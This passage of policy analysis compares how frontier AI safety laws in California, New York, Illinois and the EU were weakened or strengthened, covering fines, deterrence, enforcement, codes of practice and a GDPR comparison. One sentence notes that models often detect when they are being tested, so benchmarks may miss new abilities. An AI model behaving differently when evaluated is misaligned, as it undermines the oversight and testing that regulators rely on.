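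They also treat several basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework has to be and how the state should sort incoming incident reports. If California accepts vague frameworks, the score of 1 in the calculation will be far too high, even though the law's text will not have changed since September 2025.

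## Smaller fines and fewer enforcers

The calculation for SB 53 assumed that the state would enforce the July and September texts equally well. But the September edits also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and New York made the same cut to the RAISE Act a few months later. The San Francisco Public Press writes that New York's amendment "slashes penalties by 90%". That figure is correct for the maximum fine, but it doesn't measure how many more companies will break the law.

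### When a company obeys

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats breaking the law as a choice with costs and benefits. Applied to a company, the model predicts compliance when

p × F + L > G

Here p is the probability that the state discovers the violation and wins a penalty, F is the fine, L is whatever else the company expects to lose, such as customers, and G is what the company gains from the violation. The first term, p × F, is the expected penalty.

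For a company that is indifferent to risk, halving the chance of being fined has the same effect as halving the fine. Becker concluded that if catching offenders is expensive, a state can compensate with larger fines, which cost little to collect. SB 53's September edits instead lowered the fine and also dropped the auditors who might have found violations.

### The fines in each text

The table applies each text to a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day. The developer has spent $2 billion on computing to train its frontier models, half of it on the newest one. The third column gives the highest fine for a single violation, including a repeat violation.

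| Text | Maximum fine | For the example developer | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 and as passed | 10% of the cost of computing for the model, then 30% | $300 million | 2 days |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | 5% of the cost of computing for all frontier models, then 15% | $300 million | 2 days |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | $30 million | 5 hours |
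| RAISE Act, amended | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| SB 53, before the September edits | $10 million | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| SB 53, enacted | $1 million | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315, first full draft and final | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| AI Act, Commission proposal | None for foundation models | None | None |
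| AI Act, Parliament's text | €10 million or 2% of turnover for foundation models | $1 billion | 7 days |
| AI Act, final | €15 million or 3% of turnover for general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The maximum fines in New York's June text equaled the lowest that SB 1047 could have produced. SB 1047 covered only new models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its ceilings of 10 and 30 percent of that cost were always at least $10 million and $30 million, and they rose with the cost. By fixing the amounts, the New York State Senate had already given up most of the possible fine for the biggest developers, months before Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite.

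The $10 million fine in SB 53 is a weak baseline because it didn't last long. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the civil penalty as "unspecified". By 11 September, the committee listed the cut to $1 million among the late changes. Illinois has the opposite problem because its first full draft already had fines of $1 million and $3 million, so comparing drafts shows no cut. The drafters most likely started from the figures Hochul had agreed to in New York.

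News reports on the AI Act usually quote its highest fines, which are for banned practices such as certain kinds of biometric surveillance. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022) gives the three levels in the Commission's proposal as 6, 4 and 2 percent of worldwide turnover, or €30 million, €20 million and €10 million if higher. Mayer Brown (2023) reports that Parliament raised the top level to 7 percent. These levels did not apply to foundation models. Parliament set a lower maximum of 2 percent for breaches of their duties, and the final act allows 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage ceiling for these models therefore rose by half during the closed negotiations, although the duties Parliament had proposed for them were reduced.

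These fines are all maximums, and in all three states the amount depends on how severe the violation is, so a first offence may cost much less. But Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a copy of SB 53's penalty clause, sets the $1 million limit "per violation" without defining a violation, so a company that skipped the same promised test for ten models might face ten fines.

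### What a 90 percent cut does

If a company has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined and expects no other losses, its expected penalty is $200,000 with a $1 million fine, $2 million with a $10 million fine and $300 million with the EU's 3 percent fine. The gains in this table are invented.

| Violation | Gain | Deterred by $1 million? | By $10 million? | By 3% of turnover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
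| Skipping a summary of internal risk assessments | $100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding an embarrassing incident | $1.5 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing a model a month early, without promised tests | $400 million | No | No | No |

Cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million changes the company's decision only when the gain is between $200,000 and $2 million. If most gains are in that range, the cut removes most of the deterrence. If most violations are either trivial or worth hundreds of millions, it removes almost none, because both fines deter the trivial violations but not the large ones. Even the EU's fine doesn't deter the early release unless the chance of punishment is above about 27 percent.

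This suggests that the cut matters most for incident reports, because companies have a moderate reason to stay quiet about an incident and the state may have no other way to learn of it. A $10 million fine was already too small to affect a decision to release a model, so critics who want a fine to do so have a better case for a percentage of revenue than for restoring the old amount.

The cut has a smaller proportional effect if the company expects other losses too. If it also expects to lose $5 million in business, its total expected loss falls from $7 million to $5.2 million, or 26 percent. But a small ceiling may also lower p. A suit against a company with a large legal department could cost a state more than $1 million, and an attorney general with many other cases might not think a small fine is worth that.

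The strictness scores for the RAISE Act counted penalties as one row out of 18. That understates their importance, since the expected penalty affects how far companies comply with the duties in all the other rows. A better method is to estimate compliance with each duty under the first draft's penalties and under the final text's, then multiply each estimate by the duty's weight. If a reporting duty has a weight of 0.25 and the smaller penalties would cut compliance from 90 to 60 percent, its contribution to the score falls from 0.225 to 0.15 even though its wording is unchanged.

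### Who can sue, and when

| Law | Who enforces it | Fines before harm | Orders to stop a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Attorney general | Only for an imminent risk | Yes |
| SB 53 | Attorney general | Yes | Not in the penalty clause |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, amended | Attorney general, and the new office for registration | Yes | Not in the penalty clause |
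| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general, and the emergency management agency for registration | Yes | Not in the penalty clause |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Yes | Yes |

The enacted state laws are stronger than the final version of SB 1047 in allowing fines before harm occurs. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a company's failure to follow its own framework, even without an injury. This advantage is smaller than it looks because the law no longer forbids dangerous conduct itself.

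SB 1047 had other remedies that SB 53 lacks. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lets the attorney general recover damages, including punitive damages, and requires courts to disregard corporate structures that companies set up to avoid liability. The New York State Senate included a similar rule on corporate structures in its March 2025 bill but dropped it before passage.

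An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one can face escalating penalties for contempt. It can therefore prevent violations that a fine wouldn't deter. The developer that expects $400 million from an early release would accept a $1 million fine, but a judge could order it to wait. New York's June text allowed injunctions for any violation, while Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a copy of the amended clause, lists only fines. For violations with large gains, losing injunctions probably weakened the law more than cutting the fine did.

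Other state laws may make up for part of the loss. New York's general Executive Law lets the attorney general seek court orders against repeated or persistent illegality in business, which might cover a developer that kept ignoring its framework. California's unfair competition law allows orders against business practices that break other laws. Nobody has tested either route on a frontier AI law. Both states' frontier AI laws now lack a ban on unsafe releases, so a judge could at most hold a company to its own promises.

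The European Commission has broader powers. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. It can also fine a provider that withholds documents or denies access to a model for evaluation, which should make violations easier to find. It can impose these fines only if the violation is intentional or negligent. In California, the attorney general can issue subpoenas, but SB 53 gives nobody the right to test a model.

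New York and Illinois did add a second enforcer, though for a narrow purpose. Under the New York State Senate's amendment, the new oversight office can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current registration, after a hearing but without going to court. A full year without registration would cost $365,000, which the example developer earns in about four minutes. But the office also publishes a list of registered developers, so a missing name would be visible.

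Private citizens have almost no role in enforcing these laws. New York's June text already ruled out private suits based on the act, so Hochul's rewrite did not remove a right to sue. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois lawmakers added a similar clause by amendment. It probably changed little, since the first full draft already let only the attorney general seek fines. California's SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can win only injunctions and legal fees. New York's March 2025 bill would have entitled a mistreated employee to up to $10,000 per violation.

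None of the American frontier laws gives companies a *cure period*, a set time to fix a violation before the state can sue. Such periods are common in state privacy laws, and their absence is a point in the frontier laws' favor.

Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, SB 24-205, is the clearest case of a legislature removing enforcers. According to *Is this bill worth signing?* by the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit, the original bill let the attorney general and the state's 22 district attorneys enforce it. The final version left only the attorney general, reducing the number of possible enforcers from 23 to one.

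Cutting the number of enforcers by 96 percent, from 23 to 1, doesn't necessarily cut enforcement by 96 percent. Suppose the attorney general would pursue a given violation with a probability of 20 percent and each of the 22 district attorneys with a probability of 1 percent, all independently. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99²², or about 36 percent. Removing the district attorneys lowers it to 20 percent, a drop of a little under half. The loss is smaller if district attorneys lack the staff to investigate AI systems, and much larger if the attorney general decides for political reasons not to enforce the act, because nobody else can.

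The Coalition also objected that legislators removed the words "and correct" from a defence for companies that discover their own violations. That complaint seems mistaken, because the enacted defence covers a company that "discovers and cures" a violation.

### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reaches this conclusion about the chance of arrest specifically, as distinct from the later chances of conviction and prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's three-strikes law, under which a third felony could mean 25 years to life. They found that the threat reduced arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 percent, a modest effect for such a large increase in punishment.

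Some of the evidence for certainty is less solid. In a trial in Hawaii, courts gave probationers a few days in jail promptly after every failed drug test. Within a year, police had arrested 21 percent of them for new crimes, compared with 47 percent of a control group. A later trial of the same approach in four other places found no such improvement.

Companies may respond to the severity of penalties more than individuals do, because they have lawyers and finance departments to calculate risks. *What Works?* (2016), the main meta-analysis on corporate crime, by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found small or inconsistent effects for new laws and punishments on their own. Regular inspections combined with advice to the industry looked more promising, and combining several measures had the strongest effect. The studies covered very different offences, so a pooled figure is weak evidence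 about AI.

Environmental enforcement is a closer comparison, because the offenders are firms and the victims are often outsiders:

- Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine in a state reduced the violation rate there by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Sanctions without money had no detectable effect.
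- Sarah Stafford (2002) examined a sharp rise in federal penalties for hazardous-waste violations, in some cases about tenfold. Violations fell, but not by much.
- Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with a regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance improved only slightly, apparently because the extra random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than the regulator's own choices did.

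Stafford's study is the nearest match for the American cuts because it tested an increase in fines of roughly the same proportion. It suggests that cutting the maximum from $10 million to $1 million would reduce compliance, but by far less than 90 percent. Shimshack and Ward's result suggests that whether a state ever imposes a fine matters more than the maximum. But pulp mills report their discharges every month, so a regulator can see most violations. An attorney general has no comparable measurements from AI developers and, with only five companies, has few chances to fine one as a warning to the others.

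On this evidence, removing SB 53's audits, which would have raised the probability of punishment (p), probably weakened deterrence more than reducing the fine did. The evidence is weakest for violations that bring the largest gains. None of these studies tested a penalty worth 11 minutes of the offender's revenue against a violation worth hundreds of millions, and the model predicts that such a fine would fail to deter even if punishment were certain.

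### Publicity, contracts and negligence suits

Lawyers who advise companies tend to take the small fines more seriously than critics do. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million a "high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists the loss of public goodwill as a risk alongside the fine. Law firms have an interest in making new rules sound demanding, but L can clearly be larger than F in the formula.

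The best evidence that publicity improves compliance comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, generally about $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that other nearby workplaces then improved as much as they would have with 210 more inspections. The fines were small for most large employers.

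Studies of stock prices are less encouraging for AI safety. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. For environmental violations, an earlier study by Karpoff and others found that companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so almost none of the loss came from damaged reputation. A plausible explanation is that investors and customers punish a company that cheats them but care less about harm to strangers. A catastrophe caused by a stolen model would mostly hurt strangers. But business customers might still leave a developer that hid a security breach, since their own data could be at risk.

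Contracts can make a violation more expensive, because large customers, insurers and government buyers often require suppliers to obey the law. Breaking it could let them end an agreement worth far more than $1 million. Negligence suits are also still possible, because the bans on private suits cover only claims based on the AI acts. The Illinois General Assembly states that its act doesn't limit remedies under existing law. An injured person could use a developer's broken safety promises as evidence of carelessness, and damages after a disaster might reach billions of dollars.

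These pressures mostly depend on somebody finding out. L therefore needs its own probability, as the fine does, and a company that hides an incident avoids both. Negligence suits also require a victim, so they don't apply to near-misses. The fine matters most for violations that haven't yet hurt anyone, but the narrower incident definitions have also left the state with the least information about those violations.

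### Enforcement by late 2026

No lawsuit or fine under any of these laws appears to have been made public by early December 2026. Only two of the laws could have led to one against a frontier developer by then. SB 53 has applied since January, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August. New York's amended act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act's audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

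A year without a case in California could mean that companies complied, that violations went unnoticed, or that the attorney general is investigating in private. If the pattern in the pulp and paper industry holds for AI, other developers will learn more about p from the first fine than from the amount written in the statute.

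## Duties left to vague standards and codes of practice

In many AI laws, the legislature names a duty but leaves someone else to decide what it requires, and a state can't punish a company for breaching the duty until that is decided. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't list the risks or say which tests are good enough. A duty like this can become much weaker or stronger without any change to the law, so an analyst who compares only drafts and statutes will miss some of the weakening and sometimes some of the strengthening.

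### Who decides what a duty means

| What the law contains | Who decides the content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An open term | Courts, after a dispute | "Appropriate" safeguards in New York's June 2025 bill, "reasonable care" in SB 1047 |
| A plan that the company writes | The company | Frameworks under SB 53 |
| A technical standard | Standards bodies, in which companies take part | High-risk systems under the AI Act |
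| A code of practice | Appointed experts, after consultation | General-purpose models under the AI Act |
| An agency rule | A regulator | New York's amended RAISE Act |

Vague standards are weak until a court has applied them, because neither the company nor the state knows what they require. They can become demanding later, since a judge may expect whatever careful companies do by then. The content of a company's own plan is known from the start, but the company can rewrite it.

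Leaving the details of a duty to technical standards can delay the duty. The European standards bodies were late in writing the standards for high-risk AI systems, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for postponing the rules for those systems in 2026.

### The discretion index

The best-known measure of how much a law leaves to others comes from the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), they coded 257 major American laws and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. For each law they calculated:

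discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − share of possible constraints present)

A provision delegates if it gives a government body authority to change policy. The 14 possible constraints on that body include deadlines, spending limits, public hearings, exemptions and duties to report.

New York's amended RAISE Act works as an example. By a rough count, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has 16 main provisions, and six of them leave a decision to the new oversight office:

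- how often companies send summaries of the risks from internal use
- which other agencies see the reports
- which federal reporting rules can stand in for New York's
- what companies must disclose when they register
- whether to fine a company that doesn't register
- what further rules the act needs

The delegation share is 6 ÷ 16, or 0.375. Three of the 14 constraints appear in the act: a yearly report to the governor and legislature, a hearing before the office fines anyone, and exemptions for universities and a research consortium. The index is therefore 0.375 × (1 − 3/14), or about 0.29. A stricter coder who left out the sharing of reports and the fines, because neither changes policy much, would get about 0.20.

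The index counts only power given to government, so it leaves out a good deal that matters for AI laws. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would score close to zero, although its main duty depended on what a court thought "appropriate". The amended act also lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks, their yearly framework reviews and their reports on new models. Counting these three provisions as delegated raises the act's share from 0.375 to 0.56.

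The index also gives every delegating provision the same weight. The general power to make rules could change the act more than the other five combined, but it adds one sixteenth, just as the power to pass on reports does. An agency can use the same discretion to make a duty stricter or to excuse companies from it, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How the EU's code changed

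The AI Act calls for a code of practice on general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. They published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
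|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named systemic risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" expert testing, as appropriate | Kept as a separate commitment | Required, unless the model is judged safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses | Kept as a separate commitment | Channels for reporting serious incidents | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |
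| Models like ones already in safe use | "Less need" for full measures | "May be less need" | No outside assessment if judged safe enough | Defined test, lighter duties |

The November *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) is a doubtful baseline. The chairs called it "light in detail" and left many questions open, including when outside testing would be "counterproductive or unnecessary". They were testing ideas, so the removal of a provision from this draft is weaker evidence of dilution than a removal from a bill that a legislature had passed.

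The November draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made automated research an example under "loss of human oversight". This probably weakened the code only slightly, because companies still had to consider automated research.

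The provisions on discrimination were weakened more. In March the chairs moved discrimination from the core list to a second category, and it stayed there. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, a law firm's summary, describes this category as "only if you find it". The drafters reasoned that developers don't know all the uses others make of their models, so the companies that build products on those models should be responsible.

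This argument is fair for a hiring tool, whose maker knows how employers will use it. But the chairs themselves wrote in December that a model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many products at once, and a small company that buys access to a model is badly placed to find them. The final code still requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, so the change weakened the duty but did not remove it.

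The November draft mentioned independent testing by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators, but only "as appropriate". By March, according to the technology trade association techUK (2025), companies releasing models with systemic risk had to have independent experts evaluate those models.

The final code keeps the commitment to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

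The second exception could become a loophole if companies set conditions that no evaluator accepts. Even so, the final wording is firmer than November's, which a company could have met by deciding that testing was not appropriate. It is also firmer than the text Parliament adopted in 2023, which made outside experts optional. On this point, the experts writing the code restored some of what the negotiators had left out of the act.

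The first two drafts had a recital, or introductory clause, about new models that resemble ones already in safe use. Under the November draft, there was "less need" for full measures if the new model had the same high-impact capabilities. In December the chairs made this exemption harder to claim with two small edits. They changed the wording to "may be less need" and also required the same propensities, meaning the ways a model tends to behave.

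The final code turned the recital into a test. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, create no new kinds of harmful scenario, and have no known difference that would increase the risk. The older model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared.

A developer's new flagship will usually fail this test because it is more capable than the last one, but a cheaper, smaller version will often pass. That seems a sensible way to save effort, and it is closer to a repair than a weakening. The main danger is that benchmarks miss a new ability or tendency, which is more likely now that models often detect when they are being tested.

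The November draft of the code had companies report near-misses as well as serious incidents. The final reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which is a real loss because near-misses give warning with the least harm. But the final code adds fixed deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

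The EU's code of practice, though supposedly soft, is stricter on stolen model weights than California's or New York's law. The code counts the theft as a cybersecurity breach, so signatories must report it within five days even if no one is hurt. The two states require a report only if the theft kills or injures someone.

The November draft of the code let a company release a model even when the company's own conditions for stopping were met, if it presented a cost-benefit analysis. Under the final code, a company may proceed only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. The company writes the criteria for that judgment, but the Commission can challenge them. Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended act contains even this qualified commitment not to release an unsafe model.

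In December the chairs attached measurable targets, called performance indicators, to many commitments and expected to add more. By the third draft, the working groups had confirmed that the final code would probably contain none, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This cut may be smaller than it sounds. One December target was that 100 percent of risk tiers should have either a described mitigation or a statement that none exists yet, so a company could have met it with no mitigations at all.

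### Weakened or made workable

The chairs described their March changes as improvements, writing in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had focused on streamlining, clarifying, simplifying and adding essential details.

In *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, the AI company Hugging Face found the general transparency commitments "severely diminished". It objected that the new text discouraged companies from sharing their evaluations, which the previous draft had encouraged larger companies to do. Hugging Face hosts open models and data, so it benefits when others share. It also accepted that some of the requirements on open-source models had been redundant.

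Members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had co-led the negotiations on the AI Act, and Axel Voss, criticized the final code most strongly. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that they accused the Commission of allowing the last-minute removal of provisions on public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted.

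The complaint about transparency looks right. Under the final code, a company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company judges this first. The complaint about process also matters for measurement. Hundreds of organisations commented on the earlier drafts, and the chairs explained many of their changes in print, but the last round took place in private, like a trilogue or a chapter amendment.

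The code's chapters did not all change in the same direction at the end. European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes the March copyright section as a simplified version of December's. The law firm Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* finds that the final text then "significantly raises the bar", because unqualified commitments replaced promises of "best efforts". It is better to score the chapters separately, because scoring only the safety chapter would miss this change, and in a single score for the whole code, the stricter copyright rules would offset the loss on near-misses.

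Industry was also divided. CCIA Europe, a technology association, still considered the code a disproportionate burden. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe.

### Who signed and what the AI Office can enforce

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers were not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories had no model in the systemic-risk tier, so the safety chapter required nothing of them.

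Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the act either way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the act, though not for breaking the code itself. The code is its main guide to what the act requires of a signatory. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

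A company that signs the code can still be fined. The chairs wrote in the early drafts that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the act requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine, which gives companies a reason to sign.

The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the AI Office would treat signatories who fell short at first as acting in good faith, and would support them instead of penalising them. It says this period ends on 2 August 2025, which must be an error for 2026, since the duties only began on 2 August 2025. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the code applies in full to the newest models first.

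The act is binding and the code is not, so a weak code would not have ended the duty. The Commission could still have argued that a company following the code had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, but the case would have been awkward because the Commission had itself approved the code as adequate. In practice, the code probably sets the standard for its signatories, and the act's open wording matters mainly for companies that have not signed and for risks that the code's chairs did not foresee.

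### New York's power to make rules

New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act removed duties from the law but created an office that can add some. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services and may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

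The act lists three things the office may consider requiring: information after a critical safety incident, companies' plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of their frameworks. The attorney general can fine a large developer that fails to transmit a document "required" under the act, which probably includes documents required by a rule. A modest rule could therefore give the state the access to unredacted safety plans that the rewrite removed, and fines could enforce it.

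The office probably could not use this power to restore the ban on releasing dangerous models, because the examples all concern reporting and publication. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's smoking restrictions, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A company could make the same argument against a release ban, and its case would be stronger because the legislature passed such a ban and then repealed it.

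The office can let companies follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of New York's only if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter, and it must withdraw the option if they no longer are. It has more room to lower the standard for the quarterly summaries of internal risks, because it can agree to a slower schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises its readers to consider asking for one.

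By early December 2026 the department did not seem to have proposed any rule that would add to developers' safety duties. It had been setting up its AI oversight office, known as DIGIT. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office had hired Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director. Hochul said then that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". Requiring one would probably take a new law, which the office can recommend in its yearly reports.

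EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and that a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit was still hiring.

The department's record suggests that a rule will take time. New York enacted a law on "buy now, pay later" loans in May 2025. According to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026), the department requested information that July, released a draft for comment in February 2026 and formally proposed rules on 15 July 2026, about 14 months after enactment. At the same pace, it would formally propose a rule under the amended RAISE Act around May 2027 and adopt a final one some months later. The loan law takes effect only once the department has adopted its rules,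 whereas the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 without any.

Companies will also have a chance to weaken whatever the office proposes. In September 2016 the department proposed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. After companies objected, it issued a more flexible version that December, which made several requirements depend on each company's own assessment of its risks. It tightened the rules considerably in 2023. An analyst can therefore compare an agency rule's first draft, final text and amendments in the same way as the versions of a bill.

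### Scoring open wording

When a law passes, no one yet knows exactly what a delegated duty will require, so it makes more sense to score the duty as a range than as a single number. The lower end is what the law requires if the delegate does nothing or as little as it lawfully can, and the upper end is the most the delegate could lawfully require. When the code or rule appears, the analyst replaces the range with a score for its text and notes the date.

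When the AI Act became law in 2024, outside evaluation under the act could have scored anywhere from 0 to 3 on the scale used earlier for New York. The act's recitals allow internal or external testing, so the code of practice could have left testing entirely to companies or required outside evaluators for every top-tier model. The final code scores about 2 for signatories because its two exceptions leave out a smaller part of the cases.

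For a company that hasn't signed, the score could still be anywhere from perhaps 0 to 2. If signatories develop 80 percent of the models in the top tier, the overall score is between 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2. A few refusals to sign therefore make little difference to this score, unless the companies that refuse are the most likely to skip outside evaluation.

The same method changes the total for New York's amended act, which scored 24 out of 54 on its wording, compared with 31 for the June 2025 text:

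| Provision | Score from the wording | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| State access to the full plan | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detailed records of safety tests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All other provisions | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| **Total** | **24** | **23** | **28** |

Even if the office used its power fully, the act would still score below the June text. The ban on dangerous releases and the duty to adopt safeguards were worth 6 points, and rules on reporting can't replace them. A coder who thought the office could go further would widen the range, but would need to explain why a court would uphold such a rule.

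Probabilities can turn a range of scores into a working estimate. If there is a 40 percent chance that the office will demand full safety plans, the expected score for state access is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. The range should still appear beside the estimate, since no possible rule would score exactly 1.2.

Ranges also need an end date, or a sponsor could defend any vague law by pointing to rules that might come later. In any year without a rule in force, the score should be what the statute itself requires. New York's office is unlikely to finish a rule much before the end of 2027, so the act's first year should count as 24, or 23 if the office agrees to slower summaries. For later years, an analyst might keep the range until, say, the end of 2028, then use the lower end if no rule has appeared.

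A fixed score can also become outdated. The AI Office can encourage updates to its code, and New York's department can amend its rules, both without a legislative vote. Companies can change their own frameworks at any time, and Scott Singer and colleagues point out in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California has yet to settle how detailed those frameworks must be. The range for SB 53's published frameworks may therefore never narrow to a single score, and a yearly score based on what the companies have published is the best substitute.

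## How GDPR and other technology laws changed before adoption

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both lost provisions before they were final. Most laws do, so the losses alone don't show that AI bills are weakened more than other bills. To find out, an analyst needs a *reference class* (a set of comparable past cases) and a *base rate* (here, the share of protection that usually survives in those cases). Counting changed words doesn't measure that share, because about a third of the text changes in many ordinary bills, whether they get weaker or stronger.

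The best-documented comparison is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Like the AI laws, it put duties on powerful technology companies that lobbied hard against parts of it. Five versions of its text are also available to compare.

### From the leaked draft to the final regulation

The earliest text of the GDPR is a Commission draft dated 29 November 2011, which the civil liberties group Statewatch leaked that December. The legal news service Out-Law relayed a report that the Commission had confirmed the draft was authentic. Pignal (2011) reported in the Financial Times that it would allow fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global turnover. A columnist whose article Packet Storm reposted predicted that the draft "won't see the light of day in this form".

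The proposal that the Commission published on 25 January 2012 set a maximum fine of 2 percent. It lowered the age below which a child needed a parent's consent from 18 in the leaked draft to 13. The Commission also removed a clause that the digital rights association EDRi had praised in its *Brief overview of the leaked EU Data Protection Regulation* (2011). That clause made it harder for foreign courts and agencies to obtain Europeans' data. These changes came before any legislator had seen an official text, so a comparison that starts from the published proposal misses them. AI laws probably have early drafts like this too, but few of them leak.

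Members of the European Parliament then tabled nearly 4,000 amendments. The civil liberties committee merged them into 207, and Parliament adopted all 207 on 12 March 2014 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014). The vote was 621 to 10, with 22 abstentions (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *European Parliament Adopts Draft General Data Protection Regulation*, 2014). Parliament restored the 5 percent fine. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, told members that she supported it, although her proposal had set the fine at 2 percent.

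The Council agreed its position on the GDPR in June 2015. Negotiators reached a deal that December, the EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018.

### Four provisions at every stage

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) sets the three institutions' positions side by side. The table adds the leaked draft and the final law. A data protection officer checks an organisation's compliance from the inside.

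| Text | Highest fine | Consent | Reporting a data breach | Who needs a data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, 2011 | 5% of turnover | Explicit | 24 hours | Includes firms whose core work requires regular monitoring of people |
| Commission, 2012 | 2% or €1 million | Explicit | 24 hours where feasible | Public bodies, firms with 250 or more staff, firms whose core work is monitoring |
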